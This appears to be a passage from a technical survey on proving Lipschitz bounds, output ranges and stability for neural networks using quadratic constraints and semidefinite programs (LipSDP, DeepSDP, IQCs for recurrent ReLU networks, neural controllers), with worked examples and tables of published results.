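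Two ordinary matrix inequalities describe the complete set of constraints for the values of a single MaxMin pair. The function either leaves v as it is or swaps its entries, and M must give a non-negative quadratic form in both cases. Each case applies on only half of the plane, but every v outside that half has −v inside it, and the form is the same at both. Each condition must therefore hold on the whole plane, so copositivity isn't needed. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues prove this for Householder activations, which reflect v across a plane when v lies on one side of it and include MaxMin as a special case. They conjecture that a similar construction works for several groups. With several groups, each combination of swaps applies on a smaller part of the space, so requiring a full matrix inequality for each would be stricter than necessary.

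The table lists when each constraint is valid, where n is the number of neurons and "differences" means comparing two arbitrary inputs.

| Constraint | Unknowns | Activations | Valid for differences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight per neuron | n | Any with known slope bounds | Yes |
| Polytopic | n(2n+1), with 2ⁿ matrix inequalities | Any with slopes in [0, 1] and φ(0) = 0 | Yes |
| Doubly hyperdominant Q | n² | The same φ in all neurons, with slopes in [0, 1] and φ(0) = 0 | No |
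| Pair terms (δv₁ − δv₂)² + 2δw₁δw₂ | n(n−1)/2 | Any with slopes in [0, 1] | Yes |
| Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ | n(2n+1) | ReLU | No |
| Complete set for ReLU values | n(2n+1), with 2ⁿ copositivity conditions | ReLU | No |
| Local bounds | n | Any, while inputs stay in the assumed range | Only if the bounds cover every chord in the range |
| Distance and sum | 2 per group | GroupSort and MaxMin | Yes |

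## Bounding the sensitivity and outputs of a feedforward network

For a feedforward network, the S-procedure gives a certificate without a Lyapunov function. LipSDP uses the S-procedure to prove a Lipschitz bound. A companion method, DeepSDP, bounds the outputs that a given set of inputs can produce. Because DeepSDP works with one evaluation of the network at a time, it can also use constraints that couple neurons.

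### LipSDP

Take a network with one hidden layer, f(d) = W₂φ(W₁d + b₁) + b₂, whose activations have slopes in [0, 1]. If two inputs differ by δd, the activations' inputs differ by W₁δd, because the bias cancels. Call the difference in the activations' outputs δw, so that the network's outputs differ by W₂δw. For every diagonal Λ with non-negative entries, the slope restriction gives

2δwᵀΛ(W₁δd − δw) ≥ 0.

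(The 2019 version also allowed certain off-diagonal entries, which was the error that Pauli and colleagues corrected.) To prove that the output changes by at most L times as much as the input, we look for a Λ such that

L²|δd|² − |W₂δw|² − 2δwᵀΛ(W₁δd − δw) ≥ 0 for all δd and δw.

This holds exactly when the block matrix with rows (L²I, −W₁ᵀΛ) and (−ΛW₁, 2Λ − W₂ᵀW₂) has no negative eigenvalue. Its entries are affine in L² and Λ, so a semidefinite program can minimise L².

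The result is never worse than the product of the layers' norms. Let ‖W‖ be the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which it stretches a vector, and choose Λ = λI with λ = ‖W₂‖². Since |W₂δw|² ≤ λ|δw|², the left side of the inequality is at least

L²|δd|² − λ|W₁δd|² + λ|W₁δd − δw|²,

which is non-negative for L = ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖. The solver can only improve on this choice.

With more layers, each layer adds its own constraint and its own diagonal matrix. For two hidden layers and a final linear layer W₃, the matrix has the rows

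(L²I, −W₁ᵀΛ₁, 0)
(−Λ₁W₁, 2Λ₁, −W₂ᵀΛ₂)
(0, −Λ₂W₂, 2Λ₂ − W₃ᵀW₃).

Each further hidden layer adds a row like the middle one. The matrix is block-tridiagonal, with non-zero blocks only on the diagonal and next to it, because each constraint involves only the outputs of two neighbouring layers. For slopes in [α, β], the off-diagonal blocks gain a factor of α + β, and the diagonal block just before layer k gains a term 2αβWₖᵀΛₖWₖ.

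The same matrix can be used to bound the effect of chosen inputs on chosen outputs. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, do this by keeping only the columns of the first weight matrix for those inputs and the rows of the last for those outputs. This is useful if the outputs are different physical quantities, such as a voltage and a temperature. They can also start or end the matrix at any layer to bound the sensitivity of part of the network.

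### Same weights, different biases

Consider a network with one input and two neurons,

f(d) = ReLU(d + b₁) − ReLU(d + b₂).

Its weight matrices are the column (1, 1) and the row (1, −1). Each has norm √2, so the norm product is 2. For LipSDP, set both weights in Λ to 1 and L = 1. The form to check becomes

δd² − (δw₁ − δw₂)² − 2δw₁(δd − δw₁) − 2δw₂(δd − δw₂) = (δd − δw₁ − δw₂)²,

which is never negative, so 1 is a valid bound. No other weights can prove a smaller one. At δd = 1, δw₁ = 1 and δw₂ = 0, both constraint terms vanish, and what remains is L² − 1.

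The norm product uses only the bound that each activation's gain has absolute value at most 1. If one gain could be 1 and the other −1, the output would change twice as fast as the input. LipSDP halves the bound because it also uses the constraint that the gains are never negative.

For biases (0, −1), f rises with slope 1 between d = 0 and d = 1 and is constant elsewhere, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1 and LipSDP is exact. If the biases are equal, f is zero everywhere and the true constant is 0. LipSDP still gives 1, because the biases cancelled when we took differences and don't appear in the matrix. With equal biases, the two ReLUs switch on at the same input, so they always have the same gain. But the LipSDP bound must also cover the case where one neuron has gain 1 and the other has gain 0, which never occurs in this network.

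The gap can grow in wider networks. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* gives an example with n neurons of this kind, half with output weight 1 and half with −1. The norm product is n and the LipSDP bound is n/2, but the true Lipschitz constant can be 0 or n/2, depending only on the biases. Such errors can multiply from layer to layer in a deep network.

Another example from that paper is ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000d)). This function is always zero, because the outer ReLU never receives a positive input. Both the norm product and LipSDP give a bound of one million, because the slope would have that magnitude if both neurons could have gain 1 at once. Here neither method accounts for the range of the second neuron's input.

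### From a Lipschitz bound to a certified radius

A classifier computes one score for each label and chooses the label with the highest score. Suppose label i wins at input d, and let the margin m be the gap between its score and the next highest. The difference between two scores is the inner product of f with a vector that contains one 1, one −1 and otherwise zeros. This vector has length √2, so a change δd in the input changes the difference by at most √2·L|δd|. The label therefore cannot change as long as

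|δd| < m/(√2L).

For example, with a margin of 3 and L = 2, no input perturbation of length less than 1.06 can alter the label. We can often get a larger radius by bounding each difference fᵢ − fⱼ directly, which means replacing the last weight matrix in LipSDP with the difference between its rows i and j and solving one program for each competing label.

Hashemi and colleagues computed such a radius for one image from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Their ReLU network had hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 neurons. The global Lipschitz bound was 14.38 and m/√2 was 11.14, which gives a radius of 0.775. If every pixel changes by ε, the image moves by √784·ε = 28ε, so the certificate covers changes of up to 0.0277 per pixel, less than the 0.05 they had trained the network to withstand.

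### DeepSDP and the set of possible outputs

Sometimes we want to know which outputs are possible, not how fast they change. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) addresses this with DeepSDP, which needs three ingredients.

- **The input set.** If each input dᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, then (dᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − dᵢ) ≥ 0. Let p(d) be the sum of these products with non-negative weights. For a ball of radius 1 around zero, p(d) is μ(1 − |d|²), as before. For a set defined by several linear inequalities, products of pairs of those inequalities give p.
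- **The activations.** Let q(v, w) be a weighted sum of constraints from the previous section, which here can include the pair terms and, for ReLU, w ≥ 0 and w ≥ v.
- **The output set.** To prove that the outputs lie in a half-space, we show that aᵀf(d) ≤ s for a given direction a.

For one hidden layer, DeepSDP looks for weights such that

s − aᵀ(W₂w + b₂) − p(d) − q(W₁d + b₁, w) ≥ 0 for all d and w.

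This proves, by the S-procedure, that aᵀf(d) ≤ s for every permitted input d. Appending the constant 1 to the variables makes the condition a matrix inequality that is linear in s, so the program can minimise s. Repeating this for several directions a gives a polytope that contains the outputs.

The program can also look for the smallest ellipsoid {y : |Ay + c| ≤ 1} that contains the outputs, by minimising log det A⁻¹. The condition then contains products of the unknowns, but the standard Schur complement transformation makes it linear in A and c.

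For networks with several layers, we stack all the activations, as in LipSDP.

In the two-neuron example, DeepSDP recovers some of the information that LipSDP loses. Let t = w₁ − w₂, which is the network's output. With biases (0, −1), the two activations' inputs always differ by 1, so the pair term is t(1 − t) ≥ 0. Subtracting it with a weight of 1 gives

(1 − t) − t(1 − t) = (1 − t)² and t − t(1 − t) = t².

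Neither square can be negative, so the output lies between 0 and 1 for every input, which is its exact range. With equal biases, the pair term is −t², and weighting it by κ gives t ≤ 1/(4κ). We can make κ as large as we like, so the upper bound comes arbitrarily close to 0, and the same argument works for the lower bound. Unlike in LipSDP, the activations' inputs, including their biases, appear in the constraint. A range of outputs doesn't bound the slope between two nearby inputs, so it can't replace a Lipschitz bound.

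### The original DeepSDP experiments

The 2019 experiments used ReLU networks with random weights. In one test, the networks had two inputs, two outputs and one to four hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Each input could take any value within 0.1 of 1. The polygons from DeepSDP fitted the true output set more closely than those from an earlier semidefinite relaxation for ReLU networks, especially for the deeper networks.

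A second test used networks with ten inputs and one output, where each input could be anywhere within 0.2 of 1. For each depth, the table gives the upper bound on the output, averaged over 100 random networks. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) finds the exact maximum.

| Hidden layers | MILP (exact) | DeepSDP | Earlier semidefinite relaxation | Linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
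| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3004.9 |

DeepSDP's average bound was 5% above the exact average for one hidden layer and 24% above it for two. There are no exact values for deeper networks, so we can't tell how much of the growth from 2.52 to 218.8 comes from conservatism. DeepSDP took 0.8 seconds for one layer and 165 seconds for five. The exact method was faster for one layer, at 0.04 seconds, but took 26 seconds for two, compared with 8 for DeepSDP. Linear programming took almost no time, but its bound for five layers was nearly 14 times as large as DeepSDP's.

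Fazlyab and colleagues also tested the pair terms and found that coupling neurons in different layers tightened the bounds considerably, while coupling neurons within the same layer made no difference. Most of the pairs were redundant. Knowing in advance which ones matter would help, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons, but they left this as an open problem.

### Local Lipschitz bounds

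Certifying a radius around an input requires a Lipschitz bound that holds only near that input. LipSDP can therefore use each neuron's local slope bounds, which give a Lipschitz bound at least as tight as the one from global slope bounds.

When d ranges from 2 to 4 in the two-neuron network with biases (0, −1), both ReLUs have gain 1 and their changes cancel, so the local bound is 0, which is exact. But when both biases are 0 and d ranges from −1 to 1, each neuron can still have any gain from 0 to 1, so the bound remains 1 although the true constant is 0. The bound is loose because local ranges restrict each neuron's gain separately, without accounting for which gains occur together.

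For the MNIST network, Hashemi and colleagues found the range of each neuron's input by enclosing every activation between two straight lines. The local bound depends on the size of the region, so they used bisection to find the largest region they could certify with the bound computed for that region. This lowered the Lipschitz bound from 14.38 to 6.75 and raised the certified change per pixel from 0.0277 to 0.0589, above the 0.05 used in training. In experiments with random tanh networks, the local bound approached the global one as the region grew.

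Xu and Sivaranjani get the ranges from the Lipschitz bounds themselves. Their algorithm, ECLipsE-Gen-Local, assumes the inputs lie within a distance r of a central input and goes through the network one layer at a time.

1. For each neuron in the layer, compute a bound Lᵢ on how fast its input can change with d.
2. Evaluate the network at the centre. The neuron's input must stay within rLᵢ of its value there.
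3. Find the smallest and largest slopes of the activation over this range.
4. Use these slopes to choose the layer's weights Λ, then go on to the next layer.

The method passes a positive definite matrix M from each layer to the next, such that δwᵀMδw ≤ |δd|², where δw is the change in the layer's outputs. If a neuron in the next layer has the row of weights R = (r₁, …, rₙ), its input changes by at most √(RM⁻¹Rᵀ)·|δd|. This is the Lᵢ in the first step. Choosing the weights layer by layer also makes the computing time grow only linearly with depth.

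A small example is f(d) = tanh(2 tanh d) with d between 0.9 and 1.1. The global Lipschitz bound is 2. On this interval, the slope of the inner tanh is at most 0.487, so the input of the outer tanh changes at most 0.974 times as fast as d. That input is 1.523 at d = 1, so it stays between 1.426 and 1.621, where the slope of tanh is at most 0.206. The local Lipschitz bound is therefore 0.974·0.206 ≈ 0.201, while the true local constant is 0.199.

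The algorithm has three versions. "Acc" uses one weight per neuron and solves a small semidefinite program for each layer. "Fast" uses one weight per layer, and "CF" replaces the program with a formula. Xu and Sivaranjani first tested them on random ReLU networks with 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 neurons, using a region of radius 1. Acc's bounds were about as tight as those from LipSDP with one weight per neuron, or tighter, and its running time grew much more slowly with depth.

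They then used larger networks, with 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 neurons and the activation function ELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The full LipSDP exceeded the one-hour limit, so they split the networks into blocks of ten layers and multiplied the blocks' bounds. Acc gave a bound more than 10⁷ times smaller than split LipSDP for one network with 40 layers, and more than 10⁹ times smaller for one with 60. These factors don't measure how loose LipSDP is, because its bound covers all inputs, while Acc's covers only a ball of radius 1. Splitting the network also loosens the LipSDP bound.

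Another experiment tested the tightness of the local bounds more directly by varying the radius. The network had 30 layers of 128 neurons with leaky ReLU activations and a norm product of 3.07·10¹⁰. At the central input, the norm of its derivative was 0.0015, and no valid local bound can be smaller than that. The bound from Acc fell sharply to near this value when the radius shrank to 1/25, and the bound from Fast did so at 1/125. In a region so small that no neuron's input changes sign, such a network is affine, and its Lipschitz constant equals the norm of the derivative.

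Finally, they compared two MNIST networks, each with three hidden layers of 128 neurons and at least 98% accuracy. They trained one in the usual way and the other with a penalty on its derivatives. At every radius from 1/256 to 1/2, the second network had a smaller average Lipschitz bound over 20 random images and changed its label less often under attack. The norm product for the second network was 236, and the local bounds gave certified radii on average 6.14 times as large as those from the norm product.

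### Between norm products and exact constants

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Exact methods based on mixed-integer programming or branch and bound can take exponential time, so they are practical only for small networks. Hashemi and colleagues compared their local bounds with exact values for a ReLU network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Their bounds were tighter than those of two faster methods, one based on interval bounds and one on linear programming.

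The norm product takes very little compute, but it can be very loose. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* gives estimates of its looseness that range from a factor of about 100 to more than 10²⁰. Part of this looseness comes from how the weights are scaled. Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the function, but it can change the norm product a great deal. LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron gives the same bound before and after the rescaling.

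The paper measures this effect on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. The norm product is 26.78, and optimising the scaling lowers it to 21.94 in 31 seconds. An earlier layer-by-layer version of LipSDP reaches 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds, so better scaling accounts for just over half of the improvement on this network. For networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight, the gap between optimised scaling and LipSDP almost disappears.

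Loose slope bounds for the activations can also make the Lipschitz bound larger than necessary. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the rule behind the norm product, which is that the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of its parts' constants. It also corrects two constants that earlier papers gave as 1. The sigmoid's constant is 1/4, and that of softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, is 1/2. Fazlyab and colleagues (2019) used slopes in [0, 1] for the sigmoid. This is valid, but compared with using [0, 1/4], it multiplies both the norm product and the LipSDP bound by four for every hidden layer, or by 1,024 for five hidden layers.

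Even with the right slopes, LipSDP remains conservative because it has to cover combinations of gains that the biases rule out, and because the S-procedure is not exact for several constraints. The inexact S-procedure explains the gap in the earlier three-ReLU example. In October 2026, Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler published a method that reduces some of this conservatism by combining semidefinite programming with an exponential-time algorithm.

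## Proving a recurrent network stable

A recurrent network feeds its own output back in at the next step and can run indefinitely. Unrolling it for T steps gives a feedforward network with T copies of the weights, so LipSDP could bound its sensitivity over those steps. But LipSDP's matrix inequality grows with T, and the bound doesn't cover step T + 1. If we treat the network as a Lur'e system, a single matrix inequality covers every step.

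The network x(k+1) = φ(Wx(k) + Ud(k) + b) is already in that form, with a linear part that multiplies the last outputs by W. Ebihara and colleagues use a version with linear memory,

x(k+1) = Λx(k) + W_in w(k), w(k) = φ(W_out x(k)),

where the powers of Λ shrink to zero, so old information fades.

Suppose for now that the network has no biases. If it is stable, its state decays to zero once the input stops. A bound on the ℓ2 gain also limits the outputs. For example, if the gain is at most 2 and a network at rest receives an input of total energy 1, no output ever exceeds 2 in size, and the outputs decay to zero.

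### Early analyses

*Absolute stability conditions for discrete-time recurrent neural networks* (Jin, Nikiforuk and Gupta, 1994) derived conditions on the weight matrix from Ostrowski's theorem, which bounds eigenvalues using row and column sums. *Global asymptotic stability criteria for multilayer recurrent neural networks* (Suykens and Vandewalle, 1995) described networks with several layers as an alternating sequence of linear maps and sector-bounded nonlinearities. For continuous time, *Absolute stability and dissipativity of continuous time multilayer recurrent neural networks* (Suykens and Vandewalle, 1997) used a Lur'e-Postnikov Lyapunov function, which is a quadratic plus an integral of the nonlinearity. The paper's matrix inequalities also gave gain bounds.

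Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor (1999) continued this work in *Lur'e systems with multilayer perceptron and recurrent neural networks*, but Bendtsen and Trangbaek (2001) pointed out that some of the paper's claims and expressions were incorrect. Steil and Ritter (1999) used Popov's theorem and linear matrix inequalities to find how far a network's weights can vary over time without making it unstable.

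In *Stability analysis of discrete-time recurrent neural networks* (2002), Barabanov and Prokhorov applied absolute stability theory to trained networks with non-zero biases. Their *A new method for stability analysis of nonlinear discrete-time systems* (2003) presents a different method, which starts with a set that every trajectory must enter and shrinks it step by step.

A network with one neuron shows the advantage:

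x⁺ = tanh(2 − 1.5x).

The network has an equilibrium at about 0.723. A test that covers all slopes in [0, 1] must fail, because with slope 1 the deviation from equilibrium would grow by a factor of 1.5 at every step. But tanh is bounded, so after one step the state x lies in [−1, 1]. Applying the map repeatedly to this interval gives [0.462, 0.998], then [0.464, 0.863], then [0.607, 0.863]. On this last interval the map's slope is less than 0.95 in magnitude, so every trajectory converges to the equilibrium.

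With more neurons, the intervals become polytopes, and each step requires maximising nonconvex functions over these polytopes. *Optimization Problems Arising in Stability Analysis of Discrete Time Recurrent Neural Networks* gives conditions under which such a function has at most one local maximum on any hyperplane. It also reports that the usual absolute stability criteria give "rather weak results" for these networks. Much of the recent work on quadratic constraints is an attempt to strengthen those criteria.

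### Lifting several steps into one

The static constraints for ReLU relate neurons at the same instant. One way to relate different instants is lifting, which Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) apply to ReLU networks in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*. It treats N consecutive steps as one long step. For N = 2, without inputs and with D₁₁ = 0, the linear part becomes

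x(k+1) = A²x(k−1) + AB₁w(k−1) + B₁w(k)
v(k−1) = C₁x(k−1)
v(k) = C₁Ax(k−1) + C₁B₁w(k−1).

The vector (w(k−1), w(k)) is the output of a single layer with twice as many ReLUs. Every static ReLU constraint therefore applies to it, including those that multiply one neuron's current output by another neuron's output from the previous step. The Lyapunov function only has to decrease from one block to the next, and its matrix P stays the same size. If the state converges to zero at the block ends, it also converges to zero in between, because it can grow only by a bounded factor within a block.

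The drawback is that the blocks don't overlap, so with N = 2 the constraints can link steps 0 and 1, or steps 2 and 3, but not steps 1 and 2.

### A dynamic constraint for repeated ReLU

A constraint whose filter stores the last N values can link every pair of steps up to N apart. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2025) derived such a constraint for a single ReLU in *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, and in March 2026 they extended it to a layer of m ReLUs.

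With p = w − v, the static ReLU constraint is

pᵀQ₁p + wᵀQ₂w + 2wᵀQ₃p ≥ 0,

where all entries of Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ are non-negative except for the diagonal of Q₃, which is free.

We stack the values from time T back to time 0 into w̄ = (w(T), …, w(0)), and do the same for p̄. This gives one layer of m(T+1) ReLUs, so the static constraint still holds, with larger matrices. Because these matrices grow with T, we can't search over them, and we need a fixed set of weights that works for every T.

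Block-Toeplitz matrices, whose blocks are constant along each diagonal, solve this problem. The block that links two times depends only on how far apart they are, and is zero if they are more than N steps apart. For N = 1 and T = 2, the matrix that replaces Q₃ has the block rows

(R₀, R₁, 0)
(R₋₁, R₀, R₁)
(0, R₋₁, R₀).

Multiplying out gives

w̄ᵀQ̄₃p̄ = Σ [w(k)ᵀR₀p(k) + w(k)ᵀR₁p(k−1) + w(k−1)ᵀR₋₁p(k)],

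where the sum runs over k from 0 to T, and values before time 0 are zero. Each pair of times appears once, at the later of the two, so a filter that stores one past value has everything it needs. Doing the same for Q₁ and Q₂ turns the whole expression into Σ rᵀMr, where r contains the current and stored values. The sum is non-negative for every T, so this is a hard IQC that we can use in the dissipation test.

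The same construction gives the dynamic constraint for slope-restricted functions. Its static form is wᵀQ(v − w) = −wᵀQp ≥ 0, with Q doubly hyperdominant. The off-diagonal entries of Q₀ and all entries of the other blocks must be at most zero, and each row and column must have a non-negative sum across all the blocks.

As in the static case, the ReLU constraint includes this one as a special case, because setting Q₁ = Q₂ = 0 and Rᵢ = −Qᵢ gives the entries the required signs. The conditions on the sums are again unnecessary. For ReLU, the product of one neuron's w at one time and another's v − w at any time is never positive, so the constraint still holds when that product has a large negative weight.

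A longer horizon cannot make the best bound worse, because we can extend any certificate for horizon N to N + 1. We set the new blocks of M to zero and give the newly stored values a tiny positive weight in P, which keeps the inequality strict.

### The two-neuron example

Vahedi Noori and colleagues tested the 2026 constraint on the loop

v₁ = −0.13/(z − 0.98)·w₁ + 0.21/(z − 0.92)·w₂ + d₁
v₂ = −0.3/(z − 0.97)·w₁ − 0.1/(z − 0.91)·w₂ + d₂,

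with output e = w₁. Each fraction is a memory that retains between 91% and 98% of its contents at each step. The table gives the upper bound on the ℓ2 gain from d to e, with the average computing time over ten runs in brackets. For a fair comparison, lifting covers N + 1 steps, the same number as a filter that stores N past values.

| Constraints | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
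| ReLU, dynamic | 4.017 (0.46 s) | 1.554 (0.62 s) | 1.300 (0.90 s) | 1.136 (1.34 s) |
| ReLU, lifted | 4.017 (0.41 s) | 3.761 (0.36 s) | 3.410 (0.57 s) | 2.357 (0.79 s) |
| Slope-restricted, dynamic | 14.22 (0.39 s) | 1.787 (0.40 s) | 1.698 (0.57 s) | 1.698 (0.76 s) |
| Slope-restricted, lifted | 14.22 (0.43 s) | 8.910 (0.31 s) | 6.473 (0.36 s) | 3.308 (0.50 s) |

The bound in the third row stops improving at 1.698 because that is the exact worst-case gain for slope-restricted functions. With φ(x) = x, which has slope 1, the loop is linear, and its frequency response peaks at 1.698 near 0.37 radians per step. Only constraints that exclude this φ can give a smaller bound. For ReLU the true gain is at least 1, since a single pulse in d₁ passes straight through the first neuron. The bound of 1.136 is therefore at most 14% too high.

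In this example, using one past value helps more than using the fact that φ is ReLU. The dynamic slope-restricted bound at N = 1 is already lower than the lifted ReLU bound at N = 3. Lifting over longer blocks also improves the bounds. In another two-neuron loop from the 2024 paper, increasing the block from one step to six lowered the ReLU bound from 7.556 to 3.128 and the slope-restricted bound from 34.379 to 4.263.

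These networks are tiny. The loop in the table has two neurons and four linear states, and at N = 3 the filter adds 12 more states. With 100 neurons and the same horizon, the filter would add 600 states, and P alone would have more than 180,000 unknowns.

### Stable for ReLU but not for a linear gain

The 2025 paper used a loop with one ReLU and the linear part α(2z + 0.92)/(z² − 0.5z). The same linear part appeared in the comparison of Zames–Falb multipliers for odd and general φ. With φ(x) = x in place of the ReLU, the loop becomes unstable at α = 1.087. The table gives the largest α for which each method proved stability, for each number of time steps that the method's constraints link.

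| Constraints | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, dynamic | 0.650 | 1.455 | 169.7 | 221.2 |
| ReLU, lifted | 0.652 | 0.652 | 1.173 | 2.216 |
| Slope-restricted, dynamic | 0.650 | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Slope-restricted, lifted | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.807 | 0.848 |

Lifting needed blocks of twelve steps to reach 181.5 for ReLU. As a check, Vahedi Noori and colleagues simulated the loop at α = 100 from 20 random starting states, and every run converged to zero.

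In fact the ReLU loop is stable for every α ≥ 0, which we can prove by hand. The loop obeys

v(k+2) = 0.5v(k+1) − α(2w(k+1) + 0.92w(k)).

Since w is never negative, v stays at or below zero once it gets there. Its size then halves at each step, though the last non-zero w may first push it further down. While v is positive, each new value is less than half the previous one. Either way, v converges to zero, and so does the state, so even a limit of 221 is conservative.

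This argument assumes there is no input. With α = 2, which the dynamic ReLU constraints certify by a wide margin, adding a constant input of 1 to v moves the equilibrium to v = 0.079. ReLU has slope 1 there, and the loop is unstable at that point because α = 2 is above the linear limit. The loop can then cycle forever through v = 0.494, −1.229, −1.024 and −0.012. A non-zero bias in the neuron has the same effect, so a ReLU certificate for a network without biases doesn't apply to the same network with biases.

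### Inputs that never stop

Text, audio and sensor readings can go on indefinitely, and their energy is then infinite. Heath and colleagues prove that the ℓ2 gain still bounds the power gain, which compares the output's average energy per unit of time with the input's. The output up to time T depends only on the input up to time T, which has finite energy, so the gain bound applies up to T. Dividing by T and letting T grow gives the result.

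This limits the size of the response, but not how the response changes when the input changes slightly. In the example with constant input, the power of w is well below that of the input, but the loop never settles.

If a Zames–Falb multiplier proves the loop stable without assuming that φ is odd, then each constant input leads to a unique steady state, and the same gain bound applies to deviations from that state. A multiplier that relies on φ being odd doesn't guarantee this, because the function that acts on the deviations usually isn't odd even if φ is.

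They illustrate this with the one-neuron plant, writing g for α. An input is added to v, and the table gives upper bounds on the gain from that input to the activation's output.

| g | Around any constant input, for all φ with slopes in [0, 1] | From rest, for odd φ only | Certificate for inputs of period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.76 | 3.39 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 5.73 | 4.69 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 10.96 | 7.07 | No |
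| 0.9 | 121.28 | 12.42 | No |
| 1.0 | None | 31.74 | No |

At g = 1, a loop with an odd activation such as tanh has finite gain when it starts from rest, but the multipliers don't guarantee that the loop will settle after a constant input is switched on.

Periodic inputs need a narrower class of multipliers, which D. Altshuller introduced. Subtracting a periodic solution leaves a nonlinearity that varies over time with the same period. This nonlinearity is the same function at two times only if they are a whole number of periods apart, so the multiplier may use only those shifts. If such a multiplier proves stability and a solution with the input's period exists, that solution is unique and attracts all others. Heath and colleagues prove that a periodic solution exists for continuous-time systems with a finite number of states, a slope-restricted φ, a Lipschitz continuous input and a suitable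 Zames–Falb multiplier. They found no support for Altshuller's earlier statement that the existence of a periodic solution was well known.

For g = 0.7, the multiplier 1 − 0.16z⁻⁵ − 0.04z¹⁰ covers inputs of period 5. The simulated loop received the repeating input 1, 0.6, −0.6, −1, 0 and contained a deadzone, which outputs zero for inputs between −0.2 and 0.2 and has slope 1 outside that range. The output settled into a cycle of period 5. At g = 0.9, where no suitable multiplier exists for this period, the output never settled. Its largest repeating component had period 40. Its Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby trajectories separate, was about 0.012, and a positive exponent indicates chaos.

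This example is also a small neural network, because the deadzone equals ReLU(u − 0.2) − ReLU(−u − 0.2). So a recurrent network with two ReLUs can have a certified finite gain and still appear to respond chaotically to a simple periodic signal.

Looking for a separate multiplier for each period doesn't avoid this. Heath and colleagues show that if suitable multipliers exist for all periods, the loop already satisfies the circle criterion. For arbitrary inputs it is better to prove an incremental property directly. D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2024) do this in *An Incremental Input-to-State Stability Condition for a Class of Recurrent Neural Networks*, where they bound the distance between two trajectories by a term that fades with time and a term that depends on the difference between the inputs. For some architectures, their condition is a linear matrix inequality. Networks built to be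 contracting satisfy a similar property.

### Networks with several equilibria

Some networks need more than one stable equilibrium, for example to store a bit. The one-neuron network x⁺ = tanh(2x) has stable equilibria at ±0.9575 and an unstable one at zero. It therefore cannot be globally stable, so the aim is to find a region of attraction for each stable equilibrium.

The function V = (x − x*)² is the squared distance from the equilibrium x* = 0.9575. V decreases at every other positive x because the chord of tanh(2x) between x and x* has a slope between 0 and 1. A region defined by V ≤ c is symmetric around x*, so the largest one we can certify is the interval from 0 to 1.915, although the true region of attraction is all x > 0.

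For networks with more neurons, the usual approach combines local slope bounds with a matrix inequality that guarantees trajectories stay inside the region where the bounds hold. La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2025) treat control systems of this kind in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems*. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* that existing methods generally give conservative estimates. The semidefinite programs also require a lot of computation for large networks and are prone to numerical problems.

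Their alternative applies to neural ODEs, in which a network outputs the rate of change of x. Instead of estimating the region of attraction of a finished network, they build the network so that the region is known exactly. They train a vector field and a Lyapunov function V together, and a final layer corrects the vector field along the gradient of V so that

∇V(x)ᵀf(x) = −(1 − V(x)²)ω(x),

where ω is positive except at x = 0. This is a variant of an equation due to V.I. Zubov. V decreases wherever it is below 1, and its rate of change falls to zero as V approaches 1. The region of attraction is exactly the set where V < 1.

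For example, ẋ = −x + x³ converges to zero exactly when it starts between −1 and 1. With V = x², the left side of the equation is −2x²(1 − x²), which equals the right side when ω = 2x²/(1 + x²). The set V < 1 is the interval (−1, 1).

Harting and colleagues prove that their networks can approximate any sufficiently smooth system with an exponentially stable equilibrium at the origin throughout its region of attraction. Their experiments include regions that aren't convex, which a quadratic V can't describe exactly. The guarantee applies to the learned model, so the region is exact for the physical system only if the model is. The guarantee also covers only one equilibrium. Earlier constructions allow several stable equilibria but don't give an explicit region for each.

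## Certifying a network that controls a physical system

When a neural network π controls a machine, which control engineers call the plant, the two form the loop

x⁺ = Ax + Bu, u = π(x),

where x contains the plant's positions and speeds, and u is the force, torque or steering angle that the network commands. Engineers train such networks by reinforcement learning, or to imitate a slower controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. Neither kind of training guarantees stability.

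A global guarantee is usually unattainable. For example, a motor with limited torque can't bring an inverted pendulum back once it leans too far, whatever the controller does. A certificate therefore describes a set of starting states from which the loop provably settles. This set is an inner estimate of the region of attraction. The certificate should also hold if A and B are slightly wrong, because nobody knows a real plant exactly.

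### Keeping a learning controller stable

Researchers first used these tools to keep a loop stable while its controller was still learning. R.M. Kretchmar and colleagues (2001) placed a network in parallel with a conventional robust controller and trained it by reinforcement learning. They treated the network's nonlinearity and its changing weights as uncertainties, so their stability test covered the network during training as well as after it. C.W. Anderson and colleagues (2007) used IQCs in the same way for a recurrent network. They computed a range of weights that guaranteed stability, and the learning algorithm kept the weights within that range.

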